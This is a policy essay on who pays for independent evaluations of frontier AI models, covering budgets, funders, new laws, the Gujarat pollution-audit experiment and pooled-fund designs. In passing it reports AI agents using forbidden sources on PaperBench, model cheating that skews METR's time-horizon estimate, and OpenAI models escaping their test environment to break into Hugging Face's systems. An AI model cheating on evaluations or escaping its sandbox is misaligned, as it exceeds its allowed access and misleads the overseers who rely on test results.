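Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, because everyone needs it but nobody has enough reason to build it alone. NIST had made much the same case for software testing. Buyers need generally accepted methods to compare products, but developers are under pressure to release the next version before their competitors, so they invest too little in methods everyone could use. A government or a group of funders could pay for a benchmark once and let many evaluators use it.

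The main problem with public tests is that they leak into training data, and a model may then remember the answers. Agents can also look them up. In 10 of 646 PaperBench runs, agents used forbidden sources, including the original authors' code, and Starace and colleagues set those scores to zero. Even a test that never leaks can quickly become too easy. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language test on which models surpassed people within 18 months of its introduction.

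A publicly funded test can still keep its questions private. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures for writing and scoring a test while keeping the current questions private, under independent governance. The funder would have to keep paying for new questions. It would also have to restrict some detailed results, because the files that Every Eval Ever stores for each question can include the question and its answer.

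Private questions may not make every score more accurate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, four types of funder, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 rounds, developers decide what to improve and an evaluator publishes their scores. Funders then decide how much money to give each developer based partly on its scores, which affects the abilities that later tests measure.

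When the evaluator made all the questions private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three. One was a clinical reasoning test that mostly measured medical knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated developers were stronger, so scores rose although customers were no better off. This consistent pattern disappeared when the private questions measured the same mix of skills as the public ones.

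Dave and colleagues assumed that higher scores attract more money, and they chose what each benchmark measured. They did not observe real funders or customers, and they present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. A funder can still act on one of them cheaply by checking that private questions cover the same skills, in the same proportions, as the test they replace.

### How to ration a short budget

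A team that can't test everything can start from the decisions that the results will affect:

1. List the claims that matter, and the decision that depends on each.
2. Estimate the chance that a test would change the decision, and the loss that the change would avert. The first number reflects how uncertain the claim is, and the second reflects the stakes.
3. Multiply the two, divide by the cost of the test, and fund the tests with the highest results first.
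4. Publish the claims that the team did not test, with the reasons.

Suppose a company has $20,000 to test a customer-service agent before launch:

| Claim | Chance of changing the decision | Loss averted | Value of the test | Cost | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps customers' data private | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $12,000 | $8.30 |
| It applies the refund policy correctly | 20% | $150,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $6.00 |
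| It works well in Spanish | 30% | $60,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 | $3.00 |
| It beats a rival on a public benchmark | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $0.33 |

The first two tests cost $17,000. The remaining $3,000 would cover the benchmark, but the benchmark costs more than it is worth. The company would do better to run a smaller Spanish test, or to launch only in English and test Spanish later.

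The estimates will be rough, and for a possible catastrophe they may be little more than guesses. A team that faces such a risk should set aside money to test for it before ranking the other claims. If the team is shorter on time than money, it can divide by days of access instead of dollars.

Paying in stages can save money. For PaperBench's human baseline, Starace and colleagues had three people attempt each paper, graded the work after a week, and paid only the best of the three to continue for up to three more weeks. This shows cheaply what a strong expert can do, but not how a typical expert would perform.

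The list of untested claims should be specific enough for a reader to act on. METR's review of gpt-oss states that it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. For the customer-service agent, an entry might read, "We did not test the agent in Spanish because of cost, so it should not be used for Spanish-speaking customers."

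## Who pays now

Developers did most of the testing described in their system cards, the documents that present a new model and its test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, covers 75 public system cards and identifies who ran and who funded each evaluation they cite. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. On average, each card cited nearly five internal evaluations and roughly two from outside.

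The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some of them receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. If one large funder withdrew, the outside evidence on several companies' models could weaken at once.

The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of money, so a benchmark that a program scores overnight counts as much as a review that takes weeks. The study also depends on what evaluators and funders disclose. It leaves out tests that no system card cites, including many that outsiders publish on their own sites, so developers' share of all testing is probably below 68%.

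### Developers' own teams

A developer's own evaluators can start testing before outsiders have access, and they don't have to pay list prices for tokens. If a system card included five internal evaluations that each cost as much as a full run of PaperBench ($9,680), the computing would cost less than $50,000 per model. Staff probably cost far more, because they also build the tests, read the transcripts and repeat the work on unfinished versions of the model. Ten people each working 2,000 hours a year at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid experienced developers in one trial, would cost $3 million a year.

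The developer also decides how much testing to leave to outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". These phrases don't commit the companies to a number of tests or a budget.

An internal team depends on its employer for its computing, its deadlines and its members' jobs. It can still do good work, and it often knows the model better than anyone else. But if the company cuts the team's budget or brings a release forward, the team has no other payer.

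### Outsiders paid by the developer

OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and some decline it. The company pays in cash, in credits for using its models, or both, and never ties payment to the results. The work includes tests designed by outside laboratories, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and probing by specialists. Outside teams tested GPT-5 in areas including hacking and planning laboratory work.

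Credits cover only part of an evaluator's costs. If two people spend two weeks running and checking 1,000 rollouts, at $10 per rollout and $150 an hour for each person, the tokens cost $10,000 and the labor costs $24,000. Credits would pay for less than a third of the total. The credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value if it sells tokens at a profit.

The price of outside evaluation is hard to find out. Under the sample contract terms OpenAI has published, the terms of the agreement are confidential, and these would normally include the fee. An evaluator that signed such a contract would need OpenAI's permission to tell a rival, a donor or a regulator what it had charged.

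Some evaluators work for several developers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, lists its larger clients on its *Support Us* page. OpenAI hired it to develop FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, and again in 2026 to audit the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind hired it to evaluate a mathematics system on the same benchmark. METR and the European AI Office are also on the list, which may leave out contracts under $30,000. Having several clients makes Epoch AI less dependent on any one of them, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete on the benchmark it maintains.

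The largest sum is in an agreement from September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will be embedded evaluators who test models and their safeguards, try to make them fail, and assess the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended).

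Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, enough to pay about 670 evaluators $300,000 each (2,000 hours at $150 an hour). The agreement is unlikely to produce a team of that size inside Anthropic, because the money is for capacity in general, which could include training, software and work for other clients. The $1 billion is also the amount the companies expect to spend, not the price of a defined set of tests, so nobody can use it to calculate the cost of one evaluation.

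Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, while saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Anthropic says it is paying because neither arrangement exists yet. Among Anthropic's customers, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it depends on Anthropic both for income and for a tool its staff use.

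Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and treats financial and operational dependence on that company as threats to their independence. By then Anthropic was also working with METR and SecureBio, an organisation that tests for biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. An evaluator that Anthropic pays directly can avoid holding equity more easily than it can avoid financial dependence, although a large consultancy with many clients depends less on any one contract than a small evaluator does.

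### Donors

The evaluator METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also turns down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

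METR gives two reasons for this policy. Independent funding helps keep its research accurate, and it has let METR pursue the research it considers most promising and set standards for evidence about AI risks. A developer that pays for an evaluation usually has a particular model and release date in mind, while METR spent years building tasks and human baselines that no single release would have justified.

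Developers still give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The computing for its usual test of a model costs around $10,000, which a donor could easily cover, but longer tasks would be harder to fund. If METR added 30 week-long tasks, ran each six times and used a billion tokens per run, the tokens would cost at least $180,000 per model, even at GPT-6 Astra's rate for cached text.

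METR could buy tokens for released models if it had to, but it can get access to an unreleased model, or to a model's raw reasoning, only if the developer agrees. An evaluator funded by donors therefore depends on developers more seriously for access than for free computing, because more donations would not replace that access.

Donors also pay for work that benefits particular companies. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators worked at OpenAI for six days but, according to Charnock and colleagues, could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that the evaluators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More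 money could have bought more human analysts, but only OpenAI could have given the evaluators more access.

METR's embedded work at Anthropic is on a larger scale. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the team with equipment and workspace, and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. At $300,000 each, the six employees cost $1.8 million a year, which METR has to get from a source other than Anthropic if it keeps to its policy.

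Charnock and colleagues want this kind of assessment to become continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A team of six at each of the five developers METR has worked with (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) would cost about $9 million a year in pay. The developers would also have to pay their own staff to answer questions, supervise access and negotiate terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person at each company to reduce this work.

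AI safety also has few donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It usually finds grantees through its own research instead of taking applications, so a new evaluator may not be able to apply. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors, which shows that an evaluator can grow without its support, but METR is unusually well known.

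### Governments

Some governments run their own evaluation institutes, such as AISI in the UK and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which work with OpenAI. Governments also pay outside organizations. AISI helps fund METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The AI Office has also hired Epoch AI for technical consultations.

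A public institute can pay for computing more easily than for staff. One evaluator at $300,000 a year costs as much as testing about 85 models on AISI's suite of hacking tasks, at the earlier estimate of $3,550 each. Hiring is harder because governments often limit the salaries these institutes can offer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that it may be wise to give the bodies that would approve evaluators protection from government salary caps, funding restrictions and changes in political direction.

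A public institute depends on government support rather than a developer's money, and political priorities can change quickly. Dave and colleagues note that US policy required AI developers to report to the government until 2025. Where no law guarantees access to unreleased models, a public institute also needs the developer's cooperation, as METR does.

### Customers

The many companies and agencies that use AI systems have the clearest interest in whether those systems work for them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

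Customers cannot easily share the cost of testing, however, if a result applies only to the version and setting that the evaluator tested, as Kalkar and colleagues argue it should. In the earlier example, a company spent $17,000 testing a customer-service agent on privacy and refund policy. If the supplier updates the model four times a year and the company repeats all the work each time, testing costs $68,000 a year. Reusing the tests would save some of that, but the company would still have to run them and check the results.

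Kalkar and colleagues would consider independent verification for a model that screens job applicants, but not for the same model when it drafts emails. They want evaluators to serve customers as well as developers, and to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. All four work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which may benefit from a larger market for evaluation. Their point about customers' needs still holds, because an employer can't learn how a model ranks job applicants from a test of whether it could help build a weapon.

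A customer that pays for its own evaluation may still not get the information it needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, for data about the software it used. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency could not supply it fully or on time, which held up later audits. A customer should therefore secure the right to access system data and test records in its purchase contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

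Insurers could also commission evaluations before covering a company's use of AI. They would have good reason to want an accurate result, since they would lose money by underestimating the risk. But they would need much the same information from the developer as a customer does.

### Who has to buy an evaluation

Lawmakers have started to require or encourage outside evaluation. Several of the new laws and bills rely on "independent verification organizations", third-party evaluators that a public body has approved. The table compares the main rules and proposals:

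| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Required every year from 2028 | No approving body specified |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Optional | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed, May 2026 | Optional pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Optional | Attorney General |
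| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Twice a year | Department of Commerce |
| EU code of practice | In use | Required of companies that sign | Evaluators must be independent and adequately qualified |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No approving body specified |

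Illinois is the third US state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier-model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028.

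The developer selects the auditor. The law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires the developer to "annually retain a third party", which normally means paying one. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must also be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. That condition can hardly rule out the audit fee itself, because then auditors could accept the work only if someone else paid them. It could reasonably exclude a firm that owns shares in the developer or gets much of its income from the developer.

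The audit may involve little new testing of models. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework called for very few outside tests.

The fines for breaking the law are small for a large company. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the audit rule covers, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. If an audit costs more than $1 million, a developer will comply for other reasons, such as its reputation or the risk of being sued after an accident.

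**California** regulates AI evaluators but lets developers decide whether to hire one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how evaluators can apply for official designation and what standards they must meet. A related law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

SB 813 deals with payment more directly than the Illinois law does. It allows a designated evaluator to accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control and report relevant changes in its funding sources each year.

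The agency may find it hard to judge a reasonable market rate if contracts keep prices secret, as OpenAI's sample terms appear to do. It could ask applicants to disclose their fees in confidence. The agency must also try to avoid duplicated work by accepting reports prepared for similar rules, so an Illinois audit might count towards some of California's requirements.

Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to pay for an evaluation. According to CalMatters, one version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. The legislature also dropped a plan to charge evaluators fees to cover the state's costs. The law provides no money, so the agency will have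 to pay for the vetting from its budget.

Connecticut is offering a similar incentive on a smaller scale. The state can choose up to five evaluators to assess AI systems against its own risk standards, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That might be worth paying for if a company faces many lawsuits, but would otherwise bring it little benefit. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether such evaluators would be useful.

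The federal proposals would create far more demand for evaluations. Both would have licensed evaluators assess frontier developers for catastrophic risks every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. The Great American AI Act would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws on AI. Licensing limits which evaluators a developer can use, but does not by itself stop the developer from choosing the most convenient one or determine who pays. Ohio's bill would require licensed evaluators to be independent of the AI industry, which could be difficult for an evaluator whose only paying clients are AI companies.

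In **Europe**, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). They therefore have to arrange the evaluations, and will normally pay for them unless the evaluator has its own funding, as METR does.

These rules are most alike in barring payment that depends on the result. California bans it, OpenAI's terms rule it out, and Dave and colleagues report that third-party evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions covering contingent payment, access and recusal. Such a ban stops a developer from paying more for a favourable finding, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

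### The White House deadline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, but it has the earliest deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

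The companies choose and hire the auditors, so they will presumably pay them too. The timetable has no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, whatever it covers and however long the work takes. The auditor will also start before the company's minimum standards are due, so at first it may have few settled rules to check the company against.

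Anthropic mentioned the accord in October when it announced METR's access, but called METR, SecureBio and Accenture evaluators, not auditors. The difference could matter because an evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, while an auditor, as Illinois uses the term, checks whether the company follows its rules. One organisation could do both jobs, but they require different skills.

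Six companies are now looking for auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and existing contractors. The companies will probably hire some of the same organisations, or turn to large consultancies that are new to the work, as Anthropic did with Accenture. Either way, prices are likely to rise, which would make it harder for donors, public institutes and customers to hire the same evaluators.

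The current arrangements compare as follows:

| Payer | Who selects the evaluator | Evaluator | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in-house | Developer | Its own staff | Employer's budget and release dates |
| OpenAI, in cash or credits | OpenAI | Outside assessors | Access and future work |
| Anthropic, with Accenture's own investment | Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic's money and its coding agent |
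| Several clients, including rival developers | Each client | Epoch AI | Repeat business |
| Donors, with some public money | METR and the developer, by agreement | METR | Donations, access and free tokens |
| Government | Government | AISI, CAISI or a contractor | Political support and developers' cooperation |
| Customer | Customer | Its own staff or a hired firm | Information from the developer |
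| Developer, under Illinois law from 2028 | Developer | Independent auditor | Being hired again the next year |
| Developer, under the White House accord | Developer | External auditor | A voluntary pledge |

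## Paying evaluators without buying the result

Even when payment cannot depend on the result, a developer can hire a more lenient evaluator next time, and evaluators know this. The same problem arises wherever companies choose and pay their own inspectors. In one Indian state, researchers tested an arrangement in which someone else chose and paid the inspectors.

### Why payment might bias a finding

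The argument against having developers pay for evaluations is that developers can choose among evaluators, evaluators want repeat business, and evaluators therefore have a financial incentive to be lenient. Each step holds only under some conditions.

A developer can shop around only if several evaluators can do the work, and few can test for the most serious risks. But where evaluation is voluntary, the developer can choose not to commission any, which gives it power over even a sole supplier. Repeat business matters less to an evaluator with many clients, or to one like METR that takes no money from AI companies, although METR still needs developers to renew its access. Leniency helps an evaluator win work only if the developer prefers a flattering report to an accurate one, and a developer that wants to find weaknesses before attackers do has a reason to hire a strict evaluator.

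Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $500,000 in profit from a developer over the next five years, and a harsh report would reduce its chance of keeping that work by 40 percentage points. An honest, harsh report would then cost the evaluator $200,000 on average. A falsely lenient one would cost it $1 million in lost business if discovered, but with a 5% chance of discovery, the average cost is only $50,000. Raising the chance of discovery to at least 20% would remove the financial advantage of leniency. The other remedy is to have someone other than the developer assign the work, so that a harsh report no longer puts the $500,000 at risk.

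An evaluator can be lenient without lying. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator that wanted to please a client could choose the rule that suited the client. Kalkar and colleagues note that financial ties and personal commitments can affect which evidence experts notice and how they present it, even when they do not intend to be biased.

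### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

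It is harder to say how much of this the payment model caused. An agency can honestly overrate a security if its model underestimates the chance that many borrowers will default at once, and an agency paid by investors could make the same mistake. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help separate these explanations.

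Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the conflict-of-interest argument predicts. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's own staff were making better judgements, so honest error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

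However, both teams worked under the same payment model, so separating evaluation from sales may help even when the client pays. Neither comparison shows how many AAA ratings would have been lower if investors had paid. The payment model probably contributed to the failure, but how much is uncertain.

A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required banks to pay for ratings upfront. An agency could then keep its fee whatever grade it gave, but the bank could still take its next security to another agency.

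### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air and water, and report the readings to the state regulator.

The regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably never took all the samples.

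The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that qualified for these audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
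2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits known as back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

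Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Under those rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the back-checks found 59% above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
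| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The reduction therefore can't be explained only by the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

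Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives the reduction as 28% for air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The improvement was mainly in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

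Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above. Accurate reports changed behaviour where plants risked a serious penalty. An accurate AI evaluation may likewise change little if nobody will delay a release or impose a penalty because of it.

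Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because their estimate of the cost of reducing pollution counts only equipment.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show what a central pool would achieve by itself. Duflo and colleagues expected each change to have a weak effect alone. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable even with back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

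The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a downward trend. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonus helped. Back-checks may also work while the client still pays the auditor. After the colleges began checking plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately at other plants under those rules if one of their clients had recently been checked. Duflo and colleagues consider this evidence tentative, but it matters for AI because back-checks would be much easier to introduce than a new payment system.

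Gujarat later adopted most of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator approved random allocation, a set fee and expert rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed fee. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if auditors began colluding with the people who check them.

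Back-checking an AI evaluation could be cheap. If a rollout costs $10 to run and $25 to read, repeating and reading 200 out of 1,000 would cost $7,000. But two AI evaluators may disagree in good faith about what counts as a failure, whereas two colleges measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. The evaluators would have to agree on the scoring rules first and repeat enough rollouts to allow for chance. The Gujarat auditors also had a fixed list of pollutants to measure. An AI evaluator who chooses the tests can leave out one that is likely to give an unwelcome result, and repeating the remaining tests would not reveal the omission.

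### Who controls the money in other fields

Kalkar and colleagues look to several existing arrangements for ideas about funding AI evaluation. The arrangements give control over the money and the choice of reviewer to different parties. The table compares five of them with the Gujarat experiment:

| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who selects the reviewer | Who sets the amount | Who could withhold it |
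|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, in a pool raised for the study | Researchers, at random | Researchers | Not the plant |
| US audit oversight fees | An oversight board, from public companies and brokers | Companies still choose their own auditors | The board, under a public regulator | Nobody legally |
| US drug-review fees | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA reviews the evidence itself | Rules under a 1992 law | Not a company that wants a review |
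| UK "skilled person" review | No pool: the firm pays | The financial regulator or the firm | Terms of each review | The firm, by defying the regulator |
| Health Effects Institute | The institute, from the US government and vehicle makers | Independent committees assess projects | The sponsors | Either sponsor |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust, from Meta | The trust holds members' contracts | Meta | Meta, when the trust needs more |

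A compulsory fee can still let the company choose its reviewer. In the US, audit fees of this kind fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, but companies still hire and pay their auditors. A similar fee for AI could fund checks on evaluators' work while developers still hire and pay the evaluators.

When drug companies pay review fees, a public agency still makes the final judgement, but it judges trials that the company carried out. The equivalent for AI would be a public institute that reviews a developer's own tests. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, can order an independent "skilled person" review of a firm at the firm's expense. If the firm chooses the reviewer, the reviewer may still have an incentive to be lenient, though a regulator that ordered the review is likely to read the report closely.

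Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta initially committed $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year, to a trust it cannot revoke. Trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. Meta therefore cannot stop a member's pay over one unwelcome decision, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has two sources of money and keeps its sponsors apart from the committees that evaluate its research, so no sponsor can easily control a finding.

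### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that combines several of these features:

1. **Collect.** A law makes companies pay in advance. Their fees depend on the expected work, including the number of model families, the size of any changes and the complexity of the tests. A publicly accountable body approves the budget.
2. **Approve evaluators.** An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify and for what kinds of work. A separately governed administrator holds the money. Neither companies nor evaluators help govern the administrator.
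3. **Invite bids.** Each evaluator submits a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the access it needs.
4. **Select.** A committee first rejects plans that fall short on method, expertise or security, and only then compares costs. The developer can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but cannot choose a replacement.
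5. **Pay.** The administrator pays at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and delivery of the final assessment. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
6. **Check.** A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and disputed findings. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto that work.

Under the plan, the oversight body reviews a sample of completed evaluations, and an evaluator that does poor work can lose future assignments or its approval. The plan has no direct equivalent of Gujarat's accuracy bonus. That may be sensible while AI evaluators still disagree about methods, because a bonus for matching a second evaluator could reward both for using the same flawed test.

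Kalkar and colleagues do not specify how large the fees should be, and most of the bodies they describe do not yet exist or do not have the role proposed for them. They would also place the administrator inside the oversight body. Separate governance is meant to keep the administrator independent of that body, but political pressure on the oversight body could still affect both.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a fund that could start without a law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the first members and provide the first money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set requirements for evaluators,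 and select and pay them. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

This version would be quicker to create but easier to leave, since a company that disliked an assessment could stop contributing the next year, much as Meta could stop adding to its trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

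### What a large and a small developer might pay

The following example is illustrative. A large developer spends $40 billion a year on general-purpose AI and needs four evaluations at $1 million each. A small developer spends $50 million and needs one, which costs $100,000. The fund adds 20% for repeat tests and disputes and 10% for administration:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
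| Cost of evaluations plus 30% | $5.2 million | $130,000 |
| That cost as a share of AI spending | 0.013% | 0.26% |
| Fee at 0.05% of AI spending | $20 million | $25,000 |
| Fee at cost, with the small developer's capped at 0.05% | $5.305 million | $25,000 |

If each developer paid its own costs, the small one would pay 20 times as large a share of its spending as the large one. Charging both 0.05% would equalize the shares but raise nearly four times what the fund needs. Capping the small developer's fee would leave a gap of $105,000, and covering it would add only about 2% to the large developer's fee. With 50 such small developers, the gap would grow to about $5.25 million and covering it would double the large developer's fee.

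Charging developers a fee for each evaluation gives them a reason to describe a major change to a model as a minor one. A levy on total spending avoids this problem. It would need to count rent as well as capital spending, since a levy on capital spending alone would miss developers that rent their computing.

### Objections to taking the choice away

The administrators of a pooled fund can come under pressure, just as evaluators can. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is not a pooled fund, but a fund whose managers reported informally to politicians would face the same doubts about its independence. If the managers came from industry instead, companies could use the fund to regain the influence they had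 lost over individual evaluators.

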